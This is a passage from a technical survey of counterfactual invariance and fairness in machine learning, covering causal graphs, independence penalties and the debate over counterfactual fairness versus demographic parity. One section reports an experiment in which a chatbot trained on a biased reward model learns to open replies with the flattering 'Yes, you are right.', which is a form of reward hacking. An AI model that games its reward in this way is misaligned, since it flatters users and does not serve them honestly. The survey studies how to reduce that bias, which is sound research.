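except in cases that have probability zero. Here A can be any variable that should not influence predictions, such as the sentiment of a review, and a and a′ are two of its possible values. X is the input, and X(a) is the input that would have existed if A had been a and everything A does not influence had stayed the same. The equation does not mention the true label, so a program that gives every film three stars is perfectly invariant. When A is a sensitive attribute, the condition amounts to counterfactual fairness as Kusner and colleagues defined it, as Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, show.

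The equation must hold for each case, not just on average. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 language models whether to invite job applicants to a phone interview, using 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in having a distinctively Black or a distinctively White name. GPT-5.4-mini had almost no average gap (0.14 percentage points), but it gave the two profiles different answers in 1,775 pairs (7.4%), favouring the White name in 871 and the Black name in 904. The much older GPT-3.5-turbo had a larger gap, 2.12 points in favour of White names, but gave different answers in fewer pairs (1,396). Some of these differences may have nothing to do with race, since swapping one White name for another might also change a borderline decision.

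*Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors* (Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues, 2022) uses a weaker definition. Among cases that share a chosen set of observed characteristics, the distribution of predictions must be the same whatever value A takes. For example, suppose a lender tosses a coin for each applicant and approves men on heads and women on tails. Half of each sex gets a loan, so the distribution does not depend on sex, but every applicant would have received the opposite decision if their sex had been different. (Fawkes and Evans give the same example in abstract form.) The two definitions coincide if the chosen characteristics include all of the predictor's inputs.

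A word swap only approximates the pair X(a) and X(a′). Had a happy customer been unhappy, they would have written a different review, not the same one with "bad" in place of "great". Garg and colleagues point out that no single swap turns "Christians go to church" into "Jews go to temple". A model that passes one kind of swap may also fail another. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an experiment by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts, in which different cues for the same group changed models' responses in only partly overlapping ways. The direction of the measured bias could also depend on the cue.

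### Dividing the input into three parts

One way to build an invariant predictor would be to list everything in a text that might matter, such as topic, writing quality and tone, draw a causal graph of it all, and use only the variables that A does not influence. Veitch and colleagues call this "a herculean task". They observe that only two facts about each ingredient matter, namely how it relates to A and how it relates to Y. So they divide the input into three parts by those relations and don't try to say what the parts mean:

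- The **unaffected part**, written W here, is whatever A does not influence. It may have a causal link to Y.
- The **unlinked part** has no causal link to Y. A may influence it.
- The **shared part** has a causal link to Y, and A influences it.

The developer does not have to extract these parts by hand. Veitch and colleagues prove that, if A is discrete, there is a W such that a predictor is counterfactually invariant exactly when its predictions depend on the input only through W. Roughly, W is all the information that can be computed from the actual input and would have been the same under every value of A.

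W can contain almost no useful information. In the red-car example, X = A + U, where A is race (0 or 1) and U is aggressiveness. If X is the only input, an invariant predictor must give the same answer when X rises by 1. The digits after the decimal point don't change when X rises by 1, but if U follows a bell curve, the insurer can learn practically nothing from them about how someone drives. If race is also an input, the predictor can subtract it from X to recover U, and W then contains all the information the insurer needs.

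Such a subtraction may be rare. Fawkes and Evans prove that when all variables are discrete, in almost every causal model the only invariant predictors are those that use nothing downstream of A. If race influences every input to some degree, as many writers on fairness believe, the only invariant predictor in these models is a constant. They leave open how far this result extends to continuous variables like those in the red-car example.

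### Two graphs for reviews

The arrows between the text and the label can point either way, and Veitch and colleagues draw one graph for each direction.

In their causal-direction example, a shopping site wants to predict how many "helpful" votes a product review will get. Readers vote after reading, so the text X influences the votes Y. The variable that should not matter, A, is the reviewer's sentiment, and the stress test changes "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!". In the anti-causal example, the task is to predict the star rating Y of a film from a written review. The reviewer's opinion of the film shapes the text, so Y influences X. Here A is the film's genre, and the stress test replaces Adam Sandler, a comedy actor, with Hugh Grant, a romantic lead.

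The table gives the arrows for each part of the text, with a plausible example.

| Part of the text | Helpfulness of product reviews | Star ratings of film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Unaffected (W) | W → Y: the topic | Y → W: general praise or complaint |
| Unlinked | A → part: cheerful phrases that help nobody choose | A → part: mentions of ghosts or weddings |
| Shared | A → part → Y: length, if enthusiasts write in more detail | A → part ← Y: "Sandler", if his comedies are good and his other films bad |

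Both graphs also have a dashed line between A and Y, which stands for an association that does not come from either one influencing the other. In the first graph, the shared part is the middle of a chain, so sentiment influences helpfulness through it. In the second, it is a collider, so seeing "Sandler" in the text associates genre with rating.

The causal direction between a text and its label is not always obvious. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, notes that one can often treat a text either as the result of an opinion the writer already held or as the cause of the label an annotator gives it after reading.

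### How the unlinked part becomes a proxy

Phrases that don't help anyone choose shoes can still predict helpfulness votes because they indicate the reviewer's sentiment, which may be associated with votes (the dashed line). Veitch and colleagues give two ways this association can arise.

Confounding is one way that cheerful phrases can become associated with "helpful" votes. People who review books may be more upbeat than people who review clothing, and book buyers may also be more willing to click "helpful". The open path is then cheerful phrases ← sentiment ← product type → votes. A model trained on these reviews learns to predict more votes for cheerful reviews, although making a review more cheerful would not increase its votes.

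Selection can also create a correlation between part of an input and its label. Suppose a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, which most romantic comedies get but only excellent horror films do. If there are 100 films of each genre, half of them good, the dataset might include 40 good and 40 bad romantic comedies, along with 20 good horror films and no bad ones. Every horror film in the data is then good, but only half of the romantic comedies are. As a result, mentions of ghosts predict a high rating in the dataset, although they would not predict ratings among all 200 films.

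In fairness problems, the association can also come from how the label is recorded. Anthis and Veitch describe a case in which race affects whether the police report and prosecute a crime, but not whether someone commits it. Race then influences the recorded label Y directly, so anything that reveals race predicts Y.

The unlinked part can reveal A without being a proxy in use. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, wrote 620 CVs that differed only in a closing section on community work, activities and interests. Nine language models, asked to infer each applicant's ethnic or cultural background, identified the intended group about 76% of the time overall. They were always right when the cues were explicit, but with faint cues their accuracy ranged from 9% to 69% depending on the model. Yet when models scored the CVs for a job, any effect common to the minority backgrounds was below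 0.13 points out of 100. This is weak evidence of fair treatment, because the scores hardly distinguished between candidates, but it shows that a model can have the information without it visibly affecting the scores.

Correlations alone cannot show which part a word belongs to. Eisenstein imagines a set of restaurant reviews where 80% of those mentioning pizza and 20% of those mentioning sushi are positive. The word "pizza" is then highly informative about whether a review is positive, although replacing it with "sushi" would not change what the reviewer thought of the meal. Conversely, suppose reviewers write "was delicious" and "wasn't disgusting" equally often when they are pleased, and "wasn't delicious" and "was disgusting" equally often when they are not. Then "delicious" alone does not predict whether they are pleased, but swapping it for "disgusting" reverses the meaning. Eisenstein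 concludes that defining a spurious correlation requires knowledge of the subject.

### Purely spurious associations

In the simplest case, the shared part adds nothing. Veitch and colleagues call the association between A and Y purely spurious if

Y ⊥ X | W, A.

Once we know A and the unaffected part W, the rest of the input adds no information about the label Y, because the unlinked part was useful only as a clue to A. The condition allows A and Y to be dependent, and they usually are.

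Veitch and colleagues built a dataset that fits this description. They tossed a coin for each review in a set of Amazon clothing reviews and added a meaningless suffix to every "the" and "and", using a different suffix for heads than for tails. They then resampled the reviews so that the coin toss, A, predicted whether the rating was high. A model can exploit the suffix because it reveals A, but the suffix carries no information about the product. The words "the" and "and" carry very little, so the rest of the text contains nearly all of it.

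Few real features are this clear-cut. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish features that are irrelevant to the label, which they equate with purely spurious features, from features that are necessary but not sufficient to determine it. The title "Titanic" in a film review is usually irrelevant. Their example of a necessary feature is the word "not" in MNLI, a dataset where the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another. The word alone is an unreliable sign of contradiction because people who write contradictions overuse it, but a reader needs it to recognise that "will not grow" contradicts a statement that a sum grows over time.

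Veitch and colleagues use the same dataset in one experiment, where A is the writer's intention to use a negation. They treat the task as anti-causal because the writers received a label and wrote a sentence to fit it, whereas Joshi and colleagues draw arrows from the words to the label. Under either graph, strict invariance to negation would make a model ignore a word that a careful reader needs.

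### The part linked to both

In the lending example, postcode belongs to the unlinked part if address has no effect on approvals. If an East address adds 10 points to the chance of approval, postcode belongs to the shared part. A counterfactually invariant predictor must ignore postcode in both cases.

Veitch and colleagues prove that requiring counterfactual invariance can make predictions worse in every setting. In their example, the input X equals 1 only when Y and A both equal 1. Suppose Y is a disease that 20% of men and 20% of women have, A is being male, and X is a shadow on a scan that appears in every man with the disease and in no one else. For a sick patient, X(man) is 1 and X(woman) is 0, so an invariant predictor must treat both values of X alike. It therefore gives everyone the same score, 20%. A doctor who scores patients with the shadow at 100% and everyone else at 20% does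 better wherever there are sick men, regardless of how the association between sex and disease varies between hospitals.

This does not settle whether the doctor should use the scan. A model trained on these data would also lower the score of everyone without a shadow to 0.1/0.9, or about 11%, and this group includes all the sick women. Veitch and colleagues leave the decision to the analyst. In their view, whether a dependence through the shared part is "spurious" is a judgement about the application. Anthis and Veitch avoid the problem by assuming that the association is purely spurious, so their results do not apply to cases with the kind of variable that people argue about most, such as department choice at Berkeley.

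Labelling department as resolving would permit its use, but counterfactual invariance has no such label and rules out every influence of A on the prediction. Quinzan and colleagues consider this an advantage because nobody has to decide which variables or paths to allow. But it also means that an employer cannot base a decision on years of experience if sex influenced them, unless some adjustment cancels that influence. Path-specific fairness allows such exceptions, but it may be difficult to apply to text. The shared part of a review might include both its length, which most people would accept as a reason to call the review helpful, and its tone, which they would not. The division into three parts does not separate the two.

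Garg and colleagues faced this difficulty with toxic comments. "That's so gay" is often an insult and "That's so straight" is not, so a good classifier should score the two differently, and they call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. They could not list every such pair, so one version of their training method required similar scores only for swaps in comments that human raters had judged non-toxic. They reasoned that a harmless comment usually stays harmless when someone swaps the group it mentions, while a toxic one may depend on a stereotype about one group.

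### When the unaffected part still correlates with A

Veitch and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that their graphs leave out any common cause of A and the unaffected part W. Their training method enforces a statistical independence that every invariant predictor satisfies if the graph is right. If A and W do have a common cause, they can be correlated. A predictor that uses only W is still counterfactually invariant, but it may violate the independence, in which case the method discards more information than necessary.

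Their example of confounding comes close to this. Product type influences sentiment and votes, and surely the topic of the review as well. Suppose half the reviews are about books and half about clothing, and 80% of the book reviews and 40% of the clothing reviews are positive. Books then make up two-thirds of the positive reviews and a quarter of the negative ones. A model that scores reviews by topic alone would not change its prediction if the reviewer's mood changed. But if it scores books higher than clothing, positive reviews score higher on average than negative ones, so it must ignore the topic to make its scores independent of sentiment.

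Anthis and Veitch assume that nothing influences both a sensitive attribute and the other variables. They consider this reasonable because the other variables in a model do not usually cause someone's race or sex. Religion is a harder case because the church sports club is linked to an applicant's religion only through the parents' religion. The club therefore belongs to W, and counterfactual invariance permits its use, although the independence constraint could rule it out. Kusner and colleagues, like Chockler and Halpern, would treat the parents' religion as sensitive too, which takes the club out of W.

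## Which independence constraint each causal graph calls for

A counterfactually invariant predictor uses only W, the part of the input that A does not affect. If W is independent of A, the predictions must be too. Likewise, if W is independent of A among cases with the same label Y, the predictions must also be independent of A among those cases. Veitch and colleagues prove that the independence an invariant predictor must satisfy depends on whether the input influences the label or the label influences the input, and on why A and Y are associated.

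| Graph | Source of the association between A and Y | Independence | Fairness measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal | Confounding or selection | f(X) ⊥ A \| Y | Equalized odds |
| Causal direction | Confounding, no selection | f(X) ⊥ A | Demographic parity |
| Causal direction | Selection, no confounding, purely spurious | f(X) ⊥ A \| Y | Equalized odds |

Fawkes and Evans show that a predictor can satisfy the independence without being invariant, so the theorem holds in only one direction. Veitch and colleagues suggest that developers could take counterfactual fairness as the basic goal and use the graph to choose between demographic parity and equalized odds. They leave open whether this would be ethically sound.

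### Tracing the paths from W to A

In the anti-causal graph, every path from W to A begins W ← Y. For example, if Y is a disease and the input is an X-ray, W is the mark that the disease leaves regardless of A. If a confounder U links the disease to A, the path is W ← Y ← U → A, and Y is in the middle of a chain. If selection S links them, the path is W ← Y → S ← A, and Y is a common cause. Conditioning on Y blocks both paths. The path through the shared part, W ← Y → shared part ← A, is already blocked because the shared part is a collider. An invariant predictor's output is therefore independent of A among patients with the same diagnosis, so it satisfies equalized odds.

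Suppose that, because of a hospital's referral rules, 80% of the men and 20% of the women in its archive have the disease. An invariant predictor uses only the mark W and correctly classifies 90% of sick patients and 90% of healthy ones, whatever their sex. It flags 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74% of the men and 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26% of the women. It satisfies equalized odds but violates demographic parity by 48 percentage points, because a larger share of the men than of the women in the archive have the disease.

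Enforcing parity here would discard valid information. If the mark is binary and is the predictor's only input, the predictor can flag both sexes equally often only by ignoring the mark. With equal numbers of men and women, its accuracy would then fall from 90% to 50%.

A model that can also infer sex from the scan can instead clear about a third of the men who have the mark and flag about a third of the women who don't, so that it flags half of each sex. It is then right about 67% of the time, but two patients with the same mark can get different results because of their sex. The parity constraint therefore creates the dependence on sex that the developer wanted to avoid.

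In the causal direction, W causes Y, as when a product review influences its "helpful" votes. With confounding, the paths are W → Y ← U → A and W → Y ← shared part ← A. Y is a common effect on both paths, so neither creates an association between W and A unless we condition on Y. An invariant predictor must therefore satisfy demographic parity.

In this graph, an invariant predictor will usually violate equalized odds, because conditioning on Y opens both paths. Suppose half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones discuss how the shoes fit, and an invariant predictor labels exactly these reviews helpful. Readers find 90% of the positive reviews that discuss fit helpful and 50% of the negative ones. For reviews that don't discuss fit, the figures are 50% and 10%. Among the reviews that readers found helpful, the predictor picks out 0.9/1.4 = 64% of the positive ones and 0.5/0.6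 = 83% of the negative ones. The rates differ because readers find fewer negative reviews helpful, and the ones they do find helpful are more likely to discuss fit. Enforcing equalized odds would therefore penalise a predictor that is already invariant.

Selection in the causal direction gives the path W → Y → S ← A, which is open because the data contain only selected cases. Y is mid-chain here, so conditioning on it closes the path. But conditioning on Y also opens W → Y ← shared part ← A. This is why the theorem requires the association to be purely spurious. If the shared part adds nothing about Y once we know W and A, there is no arrow from the shared part to Y, and the second path disappears. (The exception is a shared part that W and A determine exactly, in which case the arrow could still be there.)

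The hospital numbers can arise this way too. Suppose half of all reviews have useful content, readers find 90% of these and 10% of the others helpful, and sentiment makes no difference. If the dataset keeps only a quarter of the unhelpful positive reviews and a quarter of the helpful negative ones, 80% of the remaining positive reviews and 20% of the remaining negative ones are helpful. A predictor that uses only the content again labels 74% of the positive reviews and 26% of the negative ones helpful, and it satisfies equalized odds.

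If causal-direction data have both confounding and selection, neither independence follows. The selection path is open without conditioning on Y, and conditioning on Y opens the confounding path.

Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, add the case where the label influences the attribute. Conditioning on Y closes the resulting path, W → Y → A, so the right constraint is f(X) ⊥ A | Y. They prove that no single independence constraint is valid for every kind of relationship between attribute and label. They also show that when data come from several sources and W is distributed differently in each, for example because more women visit one of the hospitals, the constraints hold only within each source.

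### The marginal and conditional penalties

Veitch and colleagues' training penalty compares the groups' whole distributions of predictions, because two groups can have the same average but different distributions. For example, everyone in one group could score 50% while half of the other group scored 10% and half scored 90%.

They use a distance called maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. Imagine applying some smooth function g to every prediction and comparing the two groups' averages of the result. The MMD is the largest difference that any g in a chosen family G can produce:

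MMD(P, Q) = max over g in G of ( E_P[g] − E_Q[g] ),

where P and Q are the two distributions and E is the average. A kernel k(s, t), which measures how similar two predictions are, defines the family and removes the need to search through it:

MMD² = E[k(s, s′)] + E[k(t, t′)] − 2E[k(s, t)].

Here s and s′ are random predictions from one group, and t and t′ are random predictions from the other. If the two distributions are the same, a pair from different groups is on average as similar as a pair from the same group, so the expression is zero. With a Gaussian kernel, the expression is zero only if the distributions are the same.

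The two penalties, for an A and a Y with two values each, are:

- **Marginal:** MMD( P(f(X) | A = 0), P(f(X) | A = 1) )
- **Conditional:** the sum, over y = 0 and y = 1, of MMD( P(f(X) | A = 0, Y = y), P(f(X) | A = 1, Y = y) )

The marginal penalty is zero exactly when demographic parity holds, and the conditional penalty is zero exactly when equalized odds holds. For yes-or-no predictions, the squared MMD is proportional to the squared gap between the groups' rates. In the hospital example, the marginal penalty therefore depends on the 48-point gap, while the conditional penalty is zero because both groups have rates of 90% among the sick and 10% among the healthy.

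The model then minimises

cross-entropy + λ × penalty,

where cross-entropy is the usual loss for classifiers, which is large when the model gives the true label a low probability. The developer picks the penalty that matches the graph and sets λ, the weight on it. Training proceeds in small batches of examples, and the program estimates the penalty afresh in each batch. Once training is over, the model no longer needs A.

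### The 2021 experiments

Veitch and colleagues tested the penalties on BERT, a small language model by today's standards. They trained it with each penalty at values of λ from 0 to 128 and measured how much the predictions changed when they altered A.

One test used the clothing reviews in which a coin toss decided which of two meaningless suffixes was added to "the" and "and". The task was to predict whether the reviewer gave at least four stars. After resampling, 30% of the reviews with one suffix had high ratings, compared with 70% of those with the other. This left 13,315 reviews for training. The researchers treated this as an anti-causal task because people write reviews to explain their ratings. They could also produce true counterfactuals by swapping the suffixes.

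With the conditional penalty, which matches the graph, swapping the suffix changed the predicted label in as few as 1.4% of reviews. With the marginal penalty, the lowest rate was 2.8%, and the models that did well on the swap test had very low accuracy. A perfectly accurate predictor would have a parity gap of 40 points in these data, so a strong marginal penalty pushes the model towards giving every review the same score.

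For a more natural test, they used the sentiment of real reviews as A and measured it by star rating. In the causal-direction version, the model predicted whether a review had received many helpful votes. In the anti-causal version, it predicted whether the product carried the tag "Clothing". They then replaced positive adjectives in the reviews with negative ones and vice versa. In both versions, models with a low value of the matching MMD changed their predictions less. In the anti-causal version, the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive to the swaps than using no penalty.

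Veitch and colleagues do not explain this increase, but the hospital example suggests a mechanism. A model trained to satisfy parity can use information about A to raise one group's scores and lower the other's.

In the causal-direction version, the researchers created an association by counting a review as helpful if its votes passed a threshold, which they set differently for positive and negative reviews. Sentiment therefore influenced the label directly, so this was not quite a case of confounding. The constraint is the same, because Y is still a common effect on the path W → Y ← A.

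They also used MNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs in which "not" is an unreliable sign of contradiction. They divided the pairs into six groups by label and by whether the second sentence contained a negation, then measured accuracy in the worst group. The conditional penalty raised worst-group accuracy considerably and lowered overall accuracy slightly, while the marginal penalty did not improve on ordinary training. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model gave every pair the same label, and its worst-group accuracy was zero.

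### Other graphs and continuous labels

The 2021 method covers two families of graphs and works most simply when A and Y have few values. Quinzan and colleagues start from any known graph and look for a set of variables S that blocks every non-causal path to the label without including anything downstream of the causal paths. If the predictions are independent of A and the other chosen characteristics given S, the predictor is invariant in their weaker, distributional sense. This independence is sufficient, whereas the one in the 2021 theorem is only necessary. However, the result also assumes that the background noise in certain variables can be recovered from the observed data.

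The requirement can be severe. If A influences a variable L, L influences the label, and S influences both A and the label, the predictions must be jointly independent of A and L among cases with the same S. A predictor that meets this requirement exactly cannot use any information from L beyond what S provides. Quinzan and colleagues note that driving the value of their penalty to zero typically makes predictions too inaccurate to be useful. They advise developers to train an unconstrained model, decide how much accuracy they are willing to lose, and use the largest penalty weight that keeps the loss within that limit.

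At each value of S, their penalty, HSCIC, compares the joint distribution of predictions and the other variables with the one they would have if independent. It handles continuous variables and several attributes at once. On the graphs from the 2021 work, it performed about as well as the MMD penalties. On the Adult income records, with sex and age as A, a nearly invariant predictor was about as accurate as one that used only variables that sex and age do not influence. That comparison relied on counterfactuals estimated by another model.

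Equalized odds is hard to enforce when the label is continuous, because it compares people with the same label. In a batch of a thousand loan applicants, hundreds may have repaid, but if the label is income, perhaps no two applicants have the same value. HSCIC deals with this by fitting regressions in every batch, which is slow and can be inaccurate.

Pogodin, Deka and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning*, found a way to do the regression once, before training. Their method, CIRCE, works in three steps:

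1. On a separate set of data, predict features of A from Y.
2. For each training case, subtract the prediction from the actual features. The residual is the part of the information about A that Y does not explain.
3. During training, penalise any association between f(X) and the residual, letting the association vary with Y.

With sufficiently flexible features, this penalty is zero exactly when f(X) ⊥ A | Y. In simulations with a 20-dimensional label, HSCIC failed completely while CIRCE still worked. CIRCE had a small advantage when the task was to estimate the camera angle in photographs of faces regardless of the lighting.

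Even so, a low penalty may be poor evidence that the independence holds. In 2020, Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters proved that no test of conditional independence can limit false alarms for every continuous distribution and still detect real dependence more often than it raises false alarms. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with variables that depend on the thirtieth decimal place of another variable. If a prediction and A both depended on Y in this way, they would look associated at every value of Y that an analyst could distinguish, even though they were independent given Y.

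He and colleagues attribute the everyday failures of kernel tests to errors in the regressions on the conditioning variable. They consider CIRCE useful as a training penalty but generally much worse as a test. The problem is far smaller when Y has only a few values, such as "repaid" and "defaulted", because an auditor can then run a separate test for each value.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later work has produced new ways of measuring dependence. For example, the penalty in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) improved group fairness metrics on four tabular datasets and one image dataset. Whichever measure developers use, they still have to decide whether to condition on Y.

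*DISCO* (Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger, 2025) addresses that question for a wider set of anti-causal graphs, which may include confounding, selection, and variables through which the label influences the input. The same constraint, f(X) ⊥ A | Y, follows for all of these graphs. An analyst may exempt intermediate variables that carry useful information, much as Kilbertus and colleagues exempt resolving variables. The data must contain every combination of A and Y. If every man in the archive were ill and every woman healthy, no penalty could separate the signs of disease from the signs of sex.

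Their penalty measures whether cases that are far apart in A also tend to be far apart in their predictions, among cases with similar labels. They compared it with earlier methods on MNLI, using a smaller relative of BERT:

| Method | Worst-group accuracy on MNLI |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 61.6% |
| Conditional MMD | 62.7% |
| CIRCE | 51.6% |
| HSCIC | 71.6% |
| Training that focuses on the worst group | 75.5% |
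| Single-shot DISCO | 76.0% |

Conditional MMD gained only about one point here, far less than the 2021 results would suggest, although the models and set-ups differed. The method that focuses on the worst group came within half a point of the best result without using a causal graph. Kavak and colleagues were testing their own method, DISCO, but they searched a wider range of settings for most of its competitors.

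Conditional MMD did better at predicting labelled sex from photographs in which selection had linked sex to skin tone. On a balanced test set, its accuracy averaged over the two sexes was 82.4%. Ordinary training reached 74.4%, the better version of DISCO reached 86.0%, and training on unbiased data reached 90.4%.

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied the MMD penalties to reward models, which predict which of two chatbot answers people will prefer and are then used to train the chatbot. An answer influences people's preference, so they drew a causal-direction graph and derived the marginal penalty. They also tried a conditional version, which compares preferred answers with each other and rejected answers with each other.

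In one experiment, the preferred answer began with "Yes, you are right." in 80% of pairs, and the rejected answer began with it in the rest. After ordinary training, the chatbot used the phrase in all 50 sampled replies for 92.7% of test prompts. The marginal penalty reduced that share to 62.6%, and the conditional penalty reduced it to 19.8%.

This seems to contradict their graph, but the researchers added the phrase according to which answer was preferred, so the label influenced A rather than the reverse. This case, which Kaur and colleagues added, calls for the conditional penalty.

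In another experiment, Wang and colleagues filtered reviews so that all the positive ones mentioned a particular topic, such as food. This is selection, which again calls for the conditional penalty. The conditional penalty left less bias than the marginal penalty for eight of nine topics, though on film reviews it made the model less accurate than ordinary training did.

The experiment on discrimination by sex, race and age used real human preferences, for which the original causal-direction graph is more plausible. The demographic terms in the conversations were sorted into 60 groups, and the penalties applied to differences between these groups. On an index where lower values mean less discrimination, ordinary training scored 0.121, the conditional penalty 0.084 and the marginal penalty 0.058. The marginal penalty outperformed the conditional one only on questions that hinted at a person's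 demographic group without stating it. The two penalties scored the same on questions that stated the group.

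## Whether a group fairness test can show counterfactual fairness

If an independence condition held for every counterfactually fair predictor and for no others, an auditor could use ordinary records to show that a lender's decisions would have been the same whatever the applicants' race. Courts sometimes ask for similar evidence. Anthis and Veitch recount that in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that a racial disparity was not enough to prove discrimination and required evidence that race had played a part.

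Anthis and Veitch argue that group fairness measures can be used to test for counterfactual fairness. They describe three common ways in which data become biased, and claim that in each of them counterfactual fairness is equivalent to a particular group fairness measure. One direction of this equivalence holds up much better than the other.

### Three graphs and three measures

In all three graphs, nothing influences A, and the association between A and Y is purely spurious. W is again the part of the input that A does not affect.

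| Source of bias | Path that matters | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | W → true label → recorded label Y ← A | Demographic parity |
| Selection on the label | W — Y → S ← A (W and Y linked in either direction) | Equalized odds |
| Selection on predictors | Y ← W → S ← A | Calibration across groups |

In the measurement error example, race affects whether the police report and prosecute a crime but not whether someone commits it. The recorded label is a collider, so W and any prediction based on it are independent of race. In the example of selection on the label, the dataset includes only people who had lab work, and illness and socioeconomic status both affect who gets tested. Conditioning on illness closes the path that this selection opens.

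For selection on predictors, Anthis and Veitch imagine a bank that has repayment records only for its own customers. People choose the bank partly because of their finances and partly because of a sensitive attribute, so the two are associated among customers. Finances also influence repayment. Among customers with the same finances, repayment no longer depends on the attribute.

The first two rows agree with the independences that Veitch and colleagues derived. The third graph and the claim that the implication holds in both directions are new. That claim assumes faithfulness, which here means that no influences of A on the prediction cancel exactly. Under this assumption, a prediction that is independent of A in the first graph cannot depend on A by any route, so changing A would not change the prediction. Anthis and Veitch extend the argument to seven other measures, such as equal false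 positive rates, and propose that developers use existing group fairness tools to detect and enforce counterfactual fairness.

They tested this on the Adult income records with an invented attribute A that half the people had. To make A influence the inputs, they changed the recorded race of people with A = 1 to "Other" with 80% probability. They then added each kind of bias and built a counterfactually fair predictor by training a model on X and A, running it on each person with both values of A, and averaging the two outputs. The table gives the differences between the groups in percentage points.

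| Bias added | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | −0.05 | 9.1 | −81.6 |
| Selection on the label | 13.2 | −0.2 | 22.3 |
| Selection on predictors | 14.3 | 7.9 | 0.4 |

The matching measure is close to zero in every row, and the other two are not. But Anthis and Veitch started with predictors they had built to be counterfactually fair. They did not look for predictors that pass the test without being counterfactually fair, so the experiment supports only one direction of the equivalence.

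### Whether counterfactual fairness is "basically" demographic parity

Rosenblatt and Witter make a broader claim in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2023), one that does not depend on the kind of bias. They first argue that counterfactually fair predictions depend only on hidden traits that are independent of A, so the predictions must be independent of A too. For the reverse direction, they take any predictor that satisfies demographic parity and declare its output to be the hidden trait. The trait is then independent of A, and a prediction equal to the trait would not change if A did.

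Suppose a lender tosses a coin and approves men on heads and women on tails. A woman approved on tails would have been refused as a man, because the coin would still have landed tails. Rosenblatt and Witter's construction treats approval as a trait of the applicant, which implies that she would also have been approved as a man. Both accounts fit the approval records equally well, but only the first describes what the lender does.

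Rosenblatt and Witter say that they consider the case where someone has only a predictor and may choose the causal model. They also cite a proof by Hamed Nilforoshan and colleagues that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness once the causal model is given. Their title and conclusion are worded less carefully, and later work has repeated the stronger claim. For example, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) treats parity and counterfactual fairness as equivalent, and rejects counterfactual fairness as a monitoring tool partly for that reason.

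Rosenblatt and Witter's own experiment shows why the choice of causal model matters. On law-school data, they compared Kusner and colleagues' method, which infers a hidden variable and predicts from it, with two simple methods that convert each person's rank within their group into the same rank in the whole population. All three passed a statistical test of demographic parity. The simple methods had slightly lower errors (0.919 and 0.921, against 0.936), but they ranked a sample of 40 Black men very differently from the causal method. Rosenblatt and Witter ask how algorithms that are fair under the same definitions can disagree so much about individuals. The likely answer is that each is fair relative to a different causal model, and we cannot tell from parity which model is right.

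The reply came from a co-author of the paper that introduced counterfactual fairness. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, gives counterexamples in both directions. The one against inferring fairness from parity uses bell curves, and we can put numbers on it. Suppose test scores average 60 in group 0 and 70 in group 1, with a standard deviation of 10 in each. A school rates applicants by how far they are above their own group's average:

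f = (X − group average) / 10.

The ratings have the same distribution in both groups, so demographic parity holds. Each person has two potential scores, X(0) in group 0 and X(1) in group 1, with correlation ρ between them. An applicant from group 0 who scored 75 has a rating of 1.5. In group 1, she would have had a rating of 1.5 × ρ on average.

If the school admits everyone with a rating above zero, it admits half of each group whatever ρ is. With ρ = 1, nobody's decision depends on their group. With ρ = 0.5, a third of applicants would have received the opposite decision in the other group, and with ρ = 0, half of them would. We cannot estimate ρ from any dataset, even one from an experiment that randomly assigned people to groups, because we only see one of each person's two ratings.

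Silva points out that familiar equations fix the value of ρ implicitly. In the red-car example, X = A + U assumes that a driver's U would be the same whatever their race, which amounts to setting ρ = 1. The predictor X − A is counterfactually fair because of that assumption. It also satisfies parity, but that doesn't prove it is counterfactually fair. In Silva's view, parity can imply counterfactual fairness only under strong causal assumptions.

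Conversely, a counterfactually fair predictor can violate parity if it uses a variable that shares a cause with A. Membership in the church sports club is an example, because the parents' religion influenced both membership and the applicant's religion. Silva adds that the 2017 definition never required treating the causes of a sensitive attribute as sensitive. According to the paper, people would usually be expected to do so, but the decision was theirs.

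More recently, Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) proved an equivalence under narrower conditions in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*. For students whose coursework reflects their sex, ability and chance, they show that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity among students of the same ability. Parity across all students is not enough. Suppose half the students of each sex are strong, and a predictor gives 80 points to strong women and weak men and 40 to everyone else. Men and women then have identical score distributions, but strong women get twice as many points as strong men.

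The proof assumes that ability is independent of sex and that a known formula recovers it from coursework and sex. It also uses a looser counterfactual. Generali Lince and colleagues imagine a student with the other sex and the same ability, but draw her luck afresh, so a noisy neighbour who disturbed her homework may be absent then. Fairness means that the two distributions of predictions are the same. The coin-tossing lender would pass, as it would under the weaker definition of Quinzan and colleagues.

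### Identical records, any degree of invariance

Fawkes and Evans examine how much statistical independence can show about individuals in the simplest setting, with two groups, two outcomes and nothing that influences both group and outcome. Each applicant then belongs to one of four types: those who would get a loan in either group, in neither, only in group 1, or only in group 0. Suppose half of each group got a loan. The table shows three of the many mixtures of types that would produce these rates.

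| Type of applicant | Mixture 1 | Mixture 2 | Mixture 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved in either group | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| Refused in either group | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| Approved only in group 1 | 50% | 25% | 0% |
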